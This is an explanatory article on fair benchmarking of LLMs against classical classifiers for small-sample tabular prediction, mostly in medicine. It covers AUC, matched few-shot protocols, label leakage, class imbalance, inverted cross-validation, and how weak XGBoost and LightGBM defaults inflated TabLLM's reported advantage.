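# Fair Benchmarking of Large Language Models Against Logistic Regression, Random Forest and XGBoost in Small-Sample Prediction

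## The classifiers, the small-sample setting and the AUC

Tabular classification is the task of predicting a category for each row of a table from the values in its columns. For example, a patient's age, blood pressure and laboratory results might be used to predict whether they will die within 30 days. A classifier learns to do this from labelled rows, whose true categories are already recorded. Logistic regression, random forest and XGBoost are three common classifiers. Since 2022, researchers have also tried large language models (LLMs), the networks behind chatbots, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. They give the LLM each row as text. Several groups report that LLMs outperform the usual classifiers when only a few labelled rows exist, but whether these reports are reliable depends on how the comparison was set up.

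Two terms come up constantly. A baseline is an existing method that serves as the yardstick for a new one; here the baselines are mostly the three classical classifiers. In a k-shot experiment each method gets k labelled rows in total. (Some papers count k per class, which doubles the number of rows in a two-class problem.)

### Where labels are scarce

Most of the examples come from medicine. The European Union counts a disease as rare if it affects no more than 5 people in 10,000, and the United States if it affects fewer than 200,000 Americans. *Does the low prevalence affect the sample size of interventional clinical trials* (Hee, Willis and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 1,567 registered phase 2 and phase 3 trials of single rare diseases. Among completed phase 2 trials, which are mid-sized tests of whether a treatment seems to work, the median ranged from 15 patients for the rarest conditions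 to 38 for the least rare, so more than half of these trials had under 50 patients. That figure does not apply to phase 2 trials in general. *Design, power, and alpha levels in randomized phase II oncology trials*, a survey of 186 cancer trials, reports a median of 100 patients.

In *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning*, Bigan and Dufour (2026) describe how a drug company could train a model for small samples on phase 2 patients and use it to simulate the larger phase 3 trial before paying for one. A single hospital could also build a decision aid from its own records.

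The row count also overstates how much information the data contains. In one of the tables that Bigan and Dufour used, 191 of 1,205 sepsis patients died, so ten patients picked at random include one or two deaths on average. A classical method can learn who dies only by comparing those one or two patients with the rest.

An LLM might help here because it can use the column names. Logistic regression treats "lactate" as a list of numbers and can learn whether high values are a bad sign only from the labelled rows. An LLM's training text contains a great deal about sepsis, including lactate. Hegselmann, Buendia and colleagues (2023) give this as their motive in *TabLLM*. Some 10,000 rare diseases have very few patients each, and medical articles may contain some of the information that more rows would have provided. Bigan and Dufour add that such knowledge should matter most when the statistical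 signal is weakest, which implies that any advantage should shrink as k grows. The argument is plausible, but an LLM may still not help on a particular table, because it may lack the relevant knowledge or the column names may be too obscure for it to apply what it knows.

### From a row to a probability

Logistic regression multiplies each column's value by a coefficient, adds the products to a constant, and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

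$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b_0 + b_1x_1 + \dots + b_dx_d)}}$$

Suppose lactate is the only column, the constant is −3 and the coefficient is 0.5. A patient with a lactate of 4 gets a sum of −1 and a probability of 0.27, and a patient with a lactate of 8 gets a sum of 1 and a probability of 0.73. Fitting means finding the coefficients that make the recorded labels most probable. With twenty columns and ten rows, many different sets of coefficients will usually separate the deaths from the survivals perfectly, and the coefficients can then grow without limit. A penalty on their size prevents this. scikit-learn's *LogisticRegression*, a standard Python implementation, applies an L2 penalty by default, which penalizes the sum of the squared coefficients. The strength of the penalty is a hyperparameter, a setting that the user chooses before fitting.

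A random forest consists of decision trees. A tree splits the rows at a threshold, such as lactate above 3, then splits each part again until every row sits in a final group, or leaf. The share of positive rows in a leaf is the tree's probability for new rows that land there. A single tree fits the noise in its training rows too closely, so the forest grows hundreds of trees and makes them differ. Each tree gets a bootstrap sample of k rows drawn at random with replacement from the k training rows, and each split considers only a random subset of the columns. With ten training rows, a bootstrap sample contains between six and seven distinct rows on average. In the original design (Breiman, 2001, *Random Forests*), each tree casts one vote for a class. The scikit-learn version instead averages the trees' probabilities, and the errors of individual trees partly cancel.

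XGBoost also adds up trees, but it grows them one after another, each correcting the running total of those before it. Chen and Guestrin (2016), in *XGBoost*, put a number on every leaf. A row's score is the sum of the numbers from all the leaves it lands in, and for a two-class problem the logistic function above turns that score into a probability. The number on a leaf has a closed form:

$$w = -\frac{G}{H + \lambda}$$

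For labels of 0 and 1, $G$ is the sum over the leaf's rows of the current probability minus the label, $H$ is the sum of $p(1-p)$, and $\lambda$ is a penalty that pulls the result towards zero. In the first tree, every row starts at a probability of 0.5, so a leaf with three positives and one negative has $G = -1$ and $H = 1$. With $\lambda = 1$ the leaf gets a value of 0.5, whereas without the penalty it would get 1. XGBoost then shrinks each new tree by a further factor, say 0.3, so the leaf contributes 0.15 and the probability for its rows moves from 0.50 to 0.54. A further penalty applies to every extra leaf. XGBoost's *Introduction to Boosted Trees* points out that the finished model has the same form as a random forest and differs only in how the trees are trained. The penalties and shrinkage protect against overfitting in large tables, but with ten rows they can also mean that the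 model learns very little.

An LLM needs text, so the first step is serialisation, which means writing the row out in words. A made-up sepsis patient might become:

> The age is 67. The lactate is 4.1 mmol/L. The systolic blood pressure is 88 mmHg. Will this patient die within 30 days? Yes or no?

The LLM answers with a word, but it also assigns a probability to every possible next word. If "yes" gets 0.6 and "no" gets 0.2, dividing 0.6 by their total gives a score of 0.75 for death. The LLM can produce this prediction without any labelled rows, which none of the classical methods can do.

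There are two common ways to give an LLM the labelled rows. In-context learning puts them in the prompt and leaves the model's weights, the numbers inside the network, unchanged. Bigan and Dufour's prompts contained a short instruction, then the training patients with their outcomes, then the patient whose outcome was to be predicted. The full prompt was sent again for every prediction. With 50 training patients it stayed under 16,000 tokens (word fragments), well within what current models accept. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the LLM further on the serialised rows and their answers. Hegselmann and colleagues did this with T0, an open model with 11 billion weights, making 30 passes over the k rows in their experiments on public tables. Fine-tuning requires choosing hyperparameters, which in-context learning avoids, and a dozen patients are too few to choose them well.

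Tabular foundation models, the best known of which is TabPFN, are networks pretrained on many tables, usually synthetic ones. They take in the labelled rows and predict the new ones in a single pass. They process values as numbers and ignore the meaning of column names, so they benefit from pretraining but don't use medical knowledge to interpret the columns.

### Counting pairs

Most of these comparisons report the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve plots the share of positives that a classifier correctly flags against the share of negatives it wrongly flags, as the cut-off for flagging a case falls. The AUC is the probability that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one, with ties counting half.

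Take five test patients. Two died (the positives), with scores of 0.9 and 0.6. Three survived, with scores of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2. That makes six pairs of one death and one survival:

| | Survived, 0.7 | Survived, 0.6 | Survived, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Died, 0.9** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Died, 0.6** | 0 | ½ | 1 |

The total is 4.5 out of 6, so the AUC is 0.75. A classifier that ranked every death above every survival would get 1. One that gave all five patients the same score would tie every pair and get 0.5, and random scoring would also get 0.5 on average. If the second patient who died had scored 0.75 instead of 0.6, the AUC would have been 1. When there are few positives, a change in one patient's score can change the AUC a lot.

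The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving all five leaves the AUC at 0.75 but lowers the first patient's predicted risk of death from 90% to 45%. The AUC does not measure calibration, which is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. It also does not take the decision threshold into account. A hospital that acts on any predicted risk above 50% would treat four of the five patients before the halving and none after it.

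The distinction between ranking and calibration matters particularly for LLMs. Bigan and Dufour found that the raw probabilities from their two models clustered near 0 and 1 and were very badly calibrated, yet the same models ranked patients well. They consider the AUC suitable for deciding whom to see first, but not for deciding how to treat an individual. A fair comparison of AUCs can therefore show only which model ranks patients better.

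### LIFT and TabLLM

In *LIFT*, Dinh, Zeng and colleagues (2022) ran the first thorough test of giving table rows to an LLM as sentences. They fine-tuned GPT-J and GPT-3 on serialised rows from a range of public datasets and compared them with logistic regression, random forest, XGBoost and other methods. Some prompts used the real column names, and others used codes such as x1 and x2. They measured accuracy, the share of correct answers, so their results cannot be converted into AUCs.

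In *LIFT*, the LLMs did respectably on full training sets. On a table of customers, fine-tuned GPT-3 reached 84.9% accuracy, against 85.2% for XGBoost, 87.1% for logistic regression and 68.2% for always guessing the more common class. With 29 labelled rows from the same table, GPT-3 reached 63.3% after fine-tuning and 60.6% with in-context learning, both worse than the constant guess. On most of the other small subsets, which had 14 to 50 rows, accuracy was also close to that of always guessing the majority class, sometimes a little above it and sometimes below. *LIFT*, often credited with showing that LLMs can compete on tables, showed this for full training sets but not for small samples. Hegselmann and colleagues read it the same way, noting that on two of its tasks the fine-tuned GPT-3 trailed logistic regression up to 250 rows.

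The small-sample claim comes from *TabLLM*, which first circulated as a preprint in 2022. With four labelled rows in total, the fine-tuned T0 had a higher average AUC than XGBoost on all nine public tables. Bigan and Dufour make a similar claim for newer LLMs and in-context learning, with 10 or 20 patients.

Suppose an LLM reaches an AUC of 0.80 and XGBoost reaches 0.70, each with 16 labelled rows. The LLM may have used medical knowledge. But the gap could also come from XGBoost settings unsuited to 16 rows, a lucky choice of patients, or test rows that appeared with their labels in the LLM's training text. An experiment can just as easily hide an LLM's advantage by using an outdated model with a clumsy prompt. What does an experimenter have to hold equal for the difference in AUC to be meaningful?

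## Giving every method the same labelled rows

A small-sample comparison is fair only if every method learns from the same labelled rows and nobody uses extra labels to set one of them up. The matched few-shot protocol below does this:

1. Remove duplicate rows, then set the test rows aside.
2. Draw k labelled rows at random from the rest. This is one training draw.
3. Give those same k rows to every method.
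4. Make every other choice inside the k rows, or fix it before looking at any labels. This covers hyperparameters, the selection of columns, the averages for rescaling numbers, the wording of the prompt and the order of the examples in it.
5. Predict the same test rows with every method and compute the AUCs.
6. Repeat from step 2 with a new draw, recording the difference between the methods each time.

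If a duplicated patient appears in both the training and test rows, the training data already contain the outcome to be predicted. In a table of 500 stomach cancer patients, Bigan and Dufour found and removed two duplicates and three pairs of patients with identical values but opposite outcomes.

The test labels don't count towards k, because they are used only to measure the result. Bigan and Dufour had records of hundreds of patients, trained on as few as ten and tested on 400 others. A hospital with only 20 patients could not do this because, as they concede, it would have almost none to spare for testing.

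### Labels from outside the k rows

Step 4 is the easiest to break. Suppose a researcher gives each method 16 labelled rows, then tries ten prompts on 200 more and keeps the best one. The LLM has benefited from 216 labels, while XGBoost has benefited from only 16. If the researcher instead tunes XGBoost on the 200 rows and does not tune the prompt, XGBoost has the advantage.

Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, call this tuned few-shot learning. In true few-shot learning, the researcher has only k labelled rows for both training and choosing how to train. Validation rows therefore count towards k, and the LLM in the example should be compared with an XGBoost model trained on all 216 rows. Perez and colleagues also warn against using settings that earlier work tuned on the same benchmark, since this indirectly uses extra labels.

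One study measured how much held-out labels help when choosing a prompt. Nine language models completed facts, such as where Dante was born, using five examples and one of about twelve prompts for each type of fact. Choosing the prompt by cross-validation within the five examples gave accuracy 5 to 7 percentage points lower than choosing it with held-out labels. For most model sizes, the prompt chosen by cross-validation had only about a 56% chance of beating a random one, and raising the number of examples to 40 did not clearly help. The order of the examples also affects accuracy, so the researchers averaged over all 120 possible orders instead of picking a good one.

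Hyperparameters were no easier to choose. Perez and colleagues compared 16 combinations of settings for ADAPET, a fine-tuning method, with 32 training examples. The average score on eight language tasks was 77.2 with the settings that scored best on a validation set, 73.9 for an average combination, and 73.0 with the settings chosen by cross-validation, so cross-validation did no better than picking at random.

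Schick and Schütze (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Prompts*, replied that a method can do well without a validation set if it handles several prompts intelligently. Their method came close to non-expert humans on seven of the 11 text tasks in the RAFT benchmark. RAFT enforces the rule by giving each task 50 labelled examples, no validation set and hidden test labels. *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (2022) reports 75.8% accuracy on RAFT for T-Few, the fine-tuning recipe that Hegselmann and colleagues later adopted, against 73.5% for a human baseline. True few-shot learning is therefore feasible, but all these results come from text tasks and old models, and the penalty for current LLMs on tables could be quite different.

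Hegselmann and colleagues followed the rule for their baselines, tuning them by four-fold cross-validation within the k labelled rows. They left their LLM's fine-tuning settings at T-Few's defaults. However, they compared several templates for writing a row as text and used the best one for their main results, which required labels beyond the k rows. Choosing the template this way probably made little difference, because the gap between the two simplest templates had vanished by eight labelled rows.

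*Language Model Representations for Efficient Few-Shot Tabular Classification* (Kang, Ram and colleagues, 2026) raises a similar objection to the published results of TabuLa-8B, an LLM fine-tuned on tables. TabuLa-8B's developers optimised one set of labelled rows and reused it for every test row. Someone with only k labelled rows couldn't do this, because they would have no other rows to choose from.

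Selecting columns can also bring in extra labels. If a researcher picks the five columns that best predict death in the whole table and then runs a 10-shot experiment, the choice of columns already uses the labels from every row. Hegselmann and colleagues did something similar with insurance claims, where each patient's history was too long for the prompt. They used a logistic regression on 256 or 4,096 patients to choose which medical conditions and procedures to include, and marked the results as a violation of the few-shot assumption. With no examples in the prompt, the AUCs for predicting death were 0.60 and 0.65, respectively. Listing each patient's most frequent conditions, which requires no labels, gave 0.67. The extra labels didn't help in this case, but they might in others.

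### Cutting columns or test rows only for the LLM

The two methods also received different inputs in the claims experiment. The LLM's input was limited to 1,024 tokens, enough for about 40 conditions or procedures per patient. Logistic regression had three yes/no columns for each of the roughly 35,000 conditions and procedures in the data, for whether it had occurred in the last 30 days, in the last year, or ever. However, the LLM's text included visit dates and the length of hospital stays, which logistic regression lacked. Hegselmann and colleagues suspect that the shortened histories limited the LLM's performance at larger k.

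One remedy is to run the baseline on both the shortened and the full records. The first run shows which method makes better use of the same information, and the second shows what a practitioner would gain or lose by choosing the LLM. *MachineLearningLM* (2025) took the simpler approach of excluding the one dataset that was too long for its model. This keeps the comparison matched but limits the conclusions to tables short enough for the model.

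Researchers may be tempted to use fewer test rows because LLM predictions are expensive and slow, while logistic regression predictions are fast and almost free. Nine training draws with 400 test patients each require 3,600 LLM predictions. Bigan and Dufour put the cost at up to 1.4 cents per prediction with 20 sepsis patients in the prompt, which comes to up to about $50 for one table and one training size. Kang and colleagues needed about 12 days of computing to run TabuLa-8B on 11 tables with at most 32 labelled rows.

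Suppose a researcher saves money by testing the LLM on 100 rows and XGBoost on all 400. If 12% of rows are positive, the LLM's AUC depends on about 12 positives, which may happen to be easier or harder to recognise than the other 36. Computing XGBoost's AUC on the same 100 rows solves this problem.

A benchmark can use less data and stay fair if it makes the same cuts for every method. In *Do You Even Need More Data?*, Grushina, Kuvshinova and colleagues (2026) cut every table with more than 5,000 rows to 1,000 before splitting it, so the LLMs and the baselines were tested on the same smaller set. Kang and colleagues compared TabuLa-8B with the other methods only on the 11 tables where they had run it. These tables contain a lot of text, which should suit an LLM, so the comparison can't support a claim about tables in general.

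### One positive row in ten

In Bigan and Dufour's leukaemia table, 72 of 584 patients have the subtype to be predicted, or about 12%. If a researcher draws k rows at random from a large population with this prevalence, the number of positives varies as follows:

| Labelled rows (k) | Positives on average | Chance of none | Chance of exactly one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 28% | 38% |
| 20 | 2.4 | 8% | 21% |
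| 50 | 6 | 0.2% | 1% |

More than a quarter of the 10-row draws contain no positives. Only the LLM can still rank patients after such a draw. Discarding these draws helps the classical methods, while assigning those methods an AUC of 0.5 on them helps the LLM. Either rule is defensible if the researcher chooses it in advance and reports it.

Most experimenters avoid the problem by stratifying, which means controlling the share of each class in the draw. Bigan and Dufour, like Kang and colleagues, kept the natural share. Hegselmann and colleagues instead drew class-balanced sets, so half the rows in a two-class problem were positive. At k = 10 and 12% prevalence, a balanced draw has five positives rather than one or two.

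Balanced draws make sense if someone can search an archive for known cases. Otherwise, at 12% prevalence, finding five positives means checking the outcomes of about 42 patients on average. A hospital that had done this would have 42 labelled rows and little reason to discard 32 of them before training XGBoost. Natural draws therefore simulate a new clinic or a small trial better.

Balanced draws can also need more positives than the training data contains. The blood donation table in Hegselmann and colleagues' study has 178 positives, about 142 of them in the training portion, but a balanced 512-shot set needs 256. They sampled with replacement, so the 512 rows include many repeats.

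When positives are rare, balancing should help the classical methods most, because they depend entirely on the labelled rows. The claims data partly support this. With balanced draws, the LLM beat logistic regression up to 64 rows for predicting death, but only up to 16 for surgery and hospitalisation. With unbalanced draws, it was ahead up to 64 rows on all three tasks. The explanation is plausible for hospitalisation, where under 4% of patients are positive and an unbalanced draw of 64 rows contains two or three positives. It is less convincing for surgery, where 39% are positive and balancing changes the draw little. The LLM results also come from a single run, so some of the shift may be chance.

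A shortage of positives causes even more trouble inside the training set. For 10 and 20 rows, Bigan and Dufour tuned their classical baselines by leave-one-out cross-validation, which fits the model on all rows but one, scores the row left out, and repeats until every row has a score. If only one of ten rows is positive, leaving it out gives the model only the nine negatives to train on. Bigan and Dufour gave the left-out positive a score of 0.5. AUC can't be computed from a single row, so the ten scores have to be ranked together, and the AUC is then the share of negatives that scored below 0.5, with ties counting half. A hyperparameter setting can therefore reach an AUC of 1 without the model having scored a positive. Most of the ten-patient sets from the leukaemia table have only one positive, so tuning on them is close to guesswork.

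Leave-one-out cross-validation can make the AUC misleadingly low. Suppose a model ignores the columns and predicts the share of positives in its training rows. With two positives in ten rows, it gives each held-out positive a score of 0.11, because one of the remaining nine rows is positive, and each held-out negative a score of 0.22, because two of the nine are. Every positive ranks below every negative, so the AUC is 0 when it should be 0.5. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (2024) documents this effect in real classifiers, including random forests whose AUCs were consistently below 0.5.

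The bias affects tuning because a logistic regression with a strong penalty behaves much like this model. Strong penalties, which small samples often need, then look worse than they are. Bigan and Dufour gave the rarer class more weight in training, which should reduce the bias. But their LLMs needed no tuning, so any failure of the inner cross-validation would have hurt only the baselines. Setting sensible hyperparameters in advance would avoid the problem.

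### Inverted cross-validation

The simplest way to carry out the protocol, fixing one test set and repeatedly drawing training rows from the rest, fails when the table is small. Bigan and Dufour wanted 400 test patients, but their stomach cancer table had only 462 after cleaning. Two random draws of 50 from the remaining 62 would share about 40 patients, so repeating the experiment would show little about the effect of changing the training set.

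Their solution was what they call inverted cross-validation. For a training size of 50, it works like this:

1. Draw a stratified sample of 450 patients from the table.
2. Divide it into nine folds of 50, each with nearly the same share of positives.
3. Train every method on one fold and test it on the other eight, which contain 400 patients.
4. Repeat until each of the nine folds has served as the training set.

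For training sizes of 10 and 20, they made the sample slightly smaller and cut it into more folds, but still picked only nine of them, at random, for training:

| Training size | Patients in the sample | Folds | Training folds | Test size | Test patients shared by any two runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 410 | 41 | 9 | 400 | 390 |
| 20 | 420 | 21 | 9 | 400 | 380 |
| 50 | 450 | 9 | 9 | 400 | 350 |

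The test size of 400 is the largest multiple of 10, 20 and 50 that leaves at least 50 patients for training in the smallest table.

Ordinary nine-fold cross-validation trains on eight folds and tests on the ninth, so any two training sets share most of their patients, while the test sets share none. Differences between runs then mostly reflect who was in the test set. In the inverted version, the training sets have no patients in common and the test sets are nearly identical. Differences between runs therefore mostly reflect who was in the training set, which is the variation a researcher most needs to see when only ten patients are labelled. However, the nine test sets can't be pooled as if they contained 3,600 separate patients, which complicates the confidence intervals.

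The design satisfies the matched protocol, since every method gets the same training folds and the same test patients. Its main weakness is that both the sample and the folds depend on one random seed, which Bigan and Dufour set to 1. They also used only nine training sets at every size, although there were 41 folds of ten patients. Using all 41 would have been useful, because results vary most at the smallest size.

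Repeated random draws have no such limit. Hegselmann and colleagues used five seeds, each of which changed both the training draw and the split into training and test rows, so their standard deviations mix variation from both. Grushina and colleagues kept one split per table and made five training draws from it, which isolates the effect of the draw. In a larger table, random draws barely overlap. If 400 of the 1,205 sepsis patients are set aside, two random draws of 50 from the rest would share about three patients. Inverted cross-validation is therefore most valuable for tables with a few hundred rows. For larger tables, a fixed test set with many random draws is simpler and just as good.

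Kang and colleagues drew a new set of labelled rows for every test row, 128 times for each k. This covers many training sets with little computation, but each model makes only one prediction. An AUC over these predictions would compare scores from 128 differently trained models, and a score of 0.6 from one model may not be equivalent to 0.6 from another. They instead reported balanced accuracy, the average of each class's share of correct predictions, which doesn't require comparing scores between models.

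### Nested draws for learning curves

Here, a learning curve plots AUC against k, usually to find where the classical methods catch up with the LLM. If the 4-shot and 8-shot sets are drawn separately, the change in AUC between them reflects both the four extra rows and chance differences between the sets. In Hegselmann and colleagues' diabetes results, XGBoost's average AUC fell from 0.72 with 16 rows to 0.69 with 32. More data seldom makes a classifier worse, so the drop is most likely due to chance.

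Nested draws reduce this noise. The researcher shuffles the available rows once and takes the first 4, the first 8, the first 16 and so on, so each set contains the previous one. Shuffling the positives and negatives separately allows the researcher to control the class shares. Ding (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data*, used nested sets for this reason, with seven sizes from 1% to 100% of the training rows and the same test set throughout.

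The drawback is that an unlucky first four rows remain in every larger set and can pull down the whole left side of the curve. A single nested sequence can therefore produce a smooth but misleading curve, so the researcher has to repeat it with new shuffles. Bigan and Dufour could have built nine sequences from their existing folds by taking the first 10 and the first 20 patients from each fold of 50 and testing every size in a sequence on the same 400 patients. Instead they drew a separate sample for each training size, so the test set stayed the same size but its members changed.

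Two teams that share a seed may still train on different data. Ding had 127 graduate students run one protocol, each on three of 18 tables, with the same seed for the split. The estimated rate at which error fell with more rows still varied by about 14% between students working on the same table and type of model. Ding attributes this to steps the protocol left open, such as how to encode categories and fill in missing values. Researchers who want others to be able to check a comparison should therefore publish the processed rows along with the seed.

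## Strong and weak classical baselines

Giving every method the same rows achieves little if one method cannot learn from them. With its default settings, XGBoost can learn very little from eight balanced labelled rows and nothing from seven. An LLM that beats it with eight rows is therefore less impressive than the reputation of boosted trees on tabular data suggests. *BoostLLM* (2026), which proposes a way to fine-tune LLMs, describes XGBoost and its relatives as "particularly robust in data-limited settings".

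### The smallest leaf

Boosting libraries limit how small a leaf can be, because a leaf with one or two rows mostly reflects noise. *Parameters Tuning*, a guide to LightGBM, a popular alternative to XGBoost, states that a leaf containing a single training row is "very unlikely to generalize well". The restriction makes sense for a table of 10,000 rows, but with ten rows it can prevent even the first split.

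In XGBoost the relevant setting is `min_child_weight`. According to the XGBoost documentation, it is the smallest sum of Hessians that a leaf may have, and its default is 1. A row's Hessian is the second derivative of its loss with respect to its score $s$. For a two-class problem with logistic loss:

$$\ell = -y\log p - (1-y)\log(1-p), \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

$$\frac{d\ell}{ds} = p - y, \qquad \frac{d^2\ell}{ds^2} = p(1-p)$$

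These are the same quantities that add up to $G$ and $H$ in the formula for a leaf's value. A row contributes at most 0.25 to $H$, when its predicted probability is 0.5, and less as that probability approaches 0 or 1. If every row starts at 0.5, a leaf needs four rows to reach a total of 1. A split creates two leaves, so it needs at least eight rows.

Older versions of XGBoost started every row at 0.5. The current version estimates the starting point from the labels for some types of problem. If it starts from the share of positives, and positives are rare, the limit becomes stricter:

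| Starting probability | Contribution per row | Rows needed per leaf | Rows needed for a split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.20 | 0.16 | 7 | 14 |
| 0.10 | 0.09 | 12 | 24 |
| 0.05 | 0.0475 | 22 | 44 |

With 20 rows at 10% prevalence, XGBoost started from the base rate will usually produce a model with no splits, because by default it requires a minimum sum of Hessians in each child node. Giving the positives extra weight makes this minimum easier to reach, since the weight also multiplies their Hessians.

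Reaching the minimum doesn't help much either. Suppose there are four positives and four negatives, and the first tree finds a split that puts three positives and one negative on one side. With a penalty of 1 and a shrinkage factor of 0.3, the probabilities move from 0.50 to 0.54 on that side and to 0.46 on the other. Each row now contributes 0.2486 instead of 0.25, so four rows add up to 0.994, just under the limit of 1, and no later tree can split. The finished model uses a single split, such as lactate above 3, and produces only two scores.

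LightGBM counts rows instead. Its official *Parameters* list gives a default minimum of 20 rows per leaf, so a node needs about 40 rows to split. The library estimates the count from the Hessians, so a leaf occasionally has slightly fewer rows than the minimum. LightGBM also has a Hessian limit like XGBoost's, but the default is only 0.001 and rarely matters. scikit-learn's histogram-based booster has the same 20-row default. Its description on OpenML, a platform for sharing datasets and models, recommends lowering the value for tables with less than a few hundred rows.

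A booster that cannot split gives every test row the same score, so its AUC is exactly 0.5 for every training draw. This makes the fault easy to spot, because the AUC of a model that has learned useless patterns varies slightly around 0.5 from draw to draw.

### TabLLM's baselines

*TabLLM* shows this pattern. Hegselmann and colleagues fine-tuned T0 on nine public tables of 748 to 48,842 rows, covering bank marketing, blood donation, Californian house prices, car ratings, German credit, diabetes, heart disease, income and the board game jungle chess. They chose only tables with meaningful column names and no more than 30 columns, conditions that suit an LLM.

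Hegselmann and colleagues used logistic regression, XGBoost, LightGBM, TabPFN and three other neural networks as baselines, but not random forest. They tuned all of them except TabPFN, which requires no tuning. The XGBoost search covered 1,944 combinations of tree depth, two penalties and the shrinkage factor. The LightGBM search covered 4,800 combinations. Neither search included the minimum leaf size.

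With four labelled rows and five seeds per table, XGBoost's AUC was 0.50 on all nine tables, with a standard deviation of 0.00, so none of the 45 trained models ranked cases better than chance. LightGBM got the same result on every table at 4, 8, 16 and 32 rows, and started to learn only at 64. LightGBM also scored exactly 0.50 with 16 rows on all three tasks in the insurance claims data.

Hegselmann and colleagues suggest that XGBoost did badly with few rows because it overfitted. That doesn't fit the four-row results. An overfitted model still ranks the test rows somehow, and its AUC changes from draw to draw, as it did for logistic regression, whose standard deviation at four rows ranged from 0.02 to 0.17. It is much more likely that the trees never split. The default limits predict that XGBoost should start learning at eight balanced rows and LightGBM at 40, and the published scores leave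 0.50 at exactly those points in the sequence of sizes. (Car has four classes, so the arithmetic is slightly different, but four rows are too few there as well.)

This explanation is an inference from the published grids and scores. The instructions that Hegselmann and colleagues released with their code refer to the paper for the tuning ranges and don't mention leaf sizes. If the explanation is right, the size of the search made no difference, because all 4,800 LightGBM combinations produced the same constant model. Even XGBoost's tuning on eight rows was uninformative, since four-fold cross-validation trains on only six of them.

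Hegselmann and colleagues checked their baselines against other papers, but only with 512 training rows or the full tables, where a minimum of 20 rows per leaf hardly matters. A baseline can pass such a check and still fail at the smaller training sizes the paper is about.

Their supplement also contains the scores needed to correct the picture. Averaged over the nine tables, the AUCs are:

| Labelled rows (k) | TabLLM | Logistic regression | XGBoost | LightGBM | TabPFN |
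|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 8 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 32 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 64 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.83 |

The size of TabLLM's advantage depends mostly on which baseline it is compared with. With 8 training rows, its AUC was 0.13 higher than XGBoost's but only 0.01 higher than TabPFN's. Its average advantage over plain logistic regression was gone by 16 rows. On the bank marketing table with 16 rows, logistic regression reached an AUC of 0.75 and TabLLM 0.65. With 32 rows, TabLLM was level with XGBoost, 0.03 behind logistic regression and 0.04 behind TabPFN.

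Hegselmann and colleagues report that TabPFN was the strongest baseline and logistic regression the second strongest. Their main results table compares TabLLM only with TabPFN and XGBoost, which they included as the best tree method. Summarizing the paper as "LLMs beat XGBoost" therefore relies on the weaker of these two comparisons.

The advantage at four rows is large on some tables. On Income, which asks whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, TabLLM reached 0.84, against 0.73 for TabPFN and 0.68 for logistic regression. On Car, it reached 0.83, against 0.64 for TabPFN and 0.61 for logistic regression. TabLLM did almost as well without any labelled rows, scoring 0.84 on Income and 0.82 on Car. Logistic regression needed 128 rows on Income and 32 on Car to beat those scores.

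Another experiment in the paper suggests where this advantage comes from. Hegselmann and colleagues shuffled the column names, so that each value appeared under the wrong name, and again fine-tuned T0 on four rows. With each row written as a simple list of names and values, the AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.54 on Car and from 0.83 to 0.75 on Income. T0 was evidently using the meaning of the names. On German credit, TabLLM also had a clear lead at four rows (0.69 against 0.58 for TabPFN), but a list without column names did better than the same list with them (0.71 against 0.64), so knowledge of the columns is a less convincing explanation there. Income is also one of the most widely used public tables, so T0 may already have been trained on it, and comparison with a stronger XGBoost baseline cannot rule this out.

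### Repairing LightGBM

Huertas (2024), in *Gradient Boosting Trees and Large Language Models for Tabular Data Few-Shot Learning*, reran LightGBM on six of the two-class tables with a minimum of one row per leaf. He also limited each tree to four leaves, halved the shrinkage factor, gave each tree a random half of the rows and columns, and made the split thresholds random. He used the same settings everywhere and did no tuning. The averages over his six tables are:

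| Labelled rows (k) | TabLLM | LightGBM in *TabLLM* | LightGBM with Huertas's settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 8 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 32 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 64 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

The repair shrinks TabLLM's lead over LightGBM from 23 points to 2 at 16 rows, but leaves a lead of 9 points at four rows. Huertas concludes that TabLLM is better with eight or fewer rows, which matches the comparison with logistic regression.

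He describes the improvement as 290%. That is the relative increase in AUC's distance above 0.5, and it is so large because the starting distance was close to zero. The average AUC over the six tables and five sizes rose from 0.55 to 0.70.

Huertas changed 11 settings at once, so we can't tell from his results how much each one contributed. He had to lower the leaf limit, because none of the other ten changes would have allowed a split with 32 rows, but random thresholds and subsampling may explain much of the resulting model's quality. He also doesn't report how much the results varied across training draws. If he chose these values after seeing results on the same six tables, Perez and colleagues' objection to borrowed settings applies to him too.

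Huertas's version may still be too restrictive. On the blood donation and diabetes tables, which contain only numbers, it scored 0.50 with four rows. LightGBM sorts numerical values into bins before building trees, and Huertas left the minimum bin size at its default of three rows. With only four rows, that leaves very little room for a split, which may be why the score stayed at 0.50 on these two tables but not on the four with categorical columns. A researcher who lowers one limit should check that another isn't still preventing splits.

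### Audits in other fields

Weak baselines have distorted results well outside tabular prediction. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning for fluid-related partial differential equations* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviewed papers that used machine learning to solve fluid dynamics equations faster than standard numerical methods. Of the 76 papers that claimed to outperform a standard method, 60 (79%) had compared against a weak baseline. A baseline is weak, for example, if the numerical solver is far more precise than the neural network and therefore slower.

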